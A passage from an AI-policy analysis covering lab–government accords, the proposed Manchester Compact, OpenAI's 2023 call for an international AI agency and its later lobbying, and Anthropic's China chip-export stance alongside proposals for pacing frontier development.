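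Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The meeting gave the labs a chance to repeat to the president what they had endorsed two weeks earlier. They may have thought a mild text was all they could get from an administration that had just dismissed the idea of pacing. Even so, every large American developer met with the government, and the agreement they reached slows none of them.

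The UK Prime Minister's Office proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30. Britain hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to win agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. China belongs to the G20, so the compact could have the coverage that the European code lacks.

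The same forum shows how hard it will be to agree on binding limits. Earlier in 2026, representatives of every G20 member, including China, endorsed the US-backed Carolina Principles, a non-binding text that favors light regulation and advises against creating new agencies for AI. The obvious step now for a lab that wants joint restraint is to ask Britain to include verification and some limit on development in the compact. Labs usually have to guess what a legislature might pass, but here they can help set the agenda.

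### Altman's international agency

OpenAI called for much stronger measures in May 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog. It could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment for projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading projects could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, a proposal similar to one Amodei made more than three years later.

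"Governance of superintelligence", a 2023 OpenAI post, called for an international agency to inspect advanced AI systems. It suggested that companies first adopt some of the agency's likely requirements voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into law. OpenAI took the first step by publishing a safety framework, joining the Seoul commitments and letting government bodies test its models. It did little for the second step until 2026, opposing California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and then asking for relief from state laws. Greg Brockman, who co-signed the post, helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state-by-state AI regulation.

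OpenAI could reply that it had proposed an agency for superintelligence, not for the models of 2024, and that it asked for mandatory testing in 2026 as models grew more dangerous. That is a fair defense of the timing, but OpenAI had itself described national law as the route to an international agency, so its opposition to duties under national law also delayed the agency. By backing the July petition, it moved modestly back toward its 2023 position.

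### Chips and the race with China

Anthropic has lobbied for years to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz. Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) treats this remark as evidence that Amodei is promoting an AI cold war.

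On one reading, Anthropic wants to win the race and talks about coordination to make winning look responsible. Chip export controls weaken its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic loses little by supporting them because Nvidia bears most of the lost sales. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, also argues that Amodei claims more about the danger of a Chinese lead than he demonstrates. He asks how a small advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. The second question is especially awkward for Anthropic, which says it may lose control of its own models.

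The other reading is that a lead gives American labs time. If they are a year ahead, they can slow down for months without falling behind. China also has more reason to accept a deal if it expects to lose the race. Amodei's plan combines export controls and talks with China for roughly this reason. He also argues that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

The problem with this plan is that a side that expects to win has little reason to want joint restraint, as the payoff table showed. Chip controls could therefore make China more willing to sign and American labs less willing, and they may also make China less likely to trust the offer. The lead helps to secure a deal only if those who hold it are willing to give it up in exchange.

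One way to tell the readings apart is by which policies a lab cites China to support. In its 2025 letter on SB 53, OpenAI cited Chinese companies as a reason to relax duties on American ones, which would use none of the American lead for safety. Amodei cites China to justify chip controls, while asking for a limit on the pace of American AI development and delaying his own company's next model. This fits the second reading better, although the six-week delay uses only a small part of a lead of six to twelve months. His case would be stronger if he said what the United States should offer China in return for verified restraint, and whether that could ever include chips.

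The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way of checking where their advanced chips are. American officials want this to catch smugglers, but verifying a pause would require similar information, because nobody can confirm that a lab has stopped training without knowing where the large clusters of chips are. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments also took early steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not slow AI development, but it gives the labs a specific measure to ask both governments to build on.
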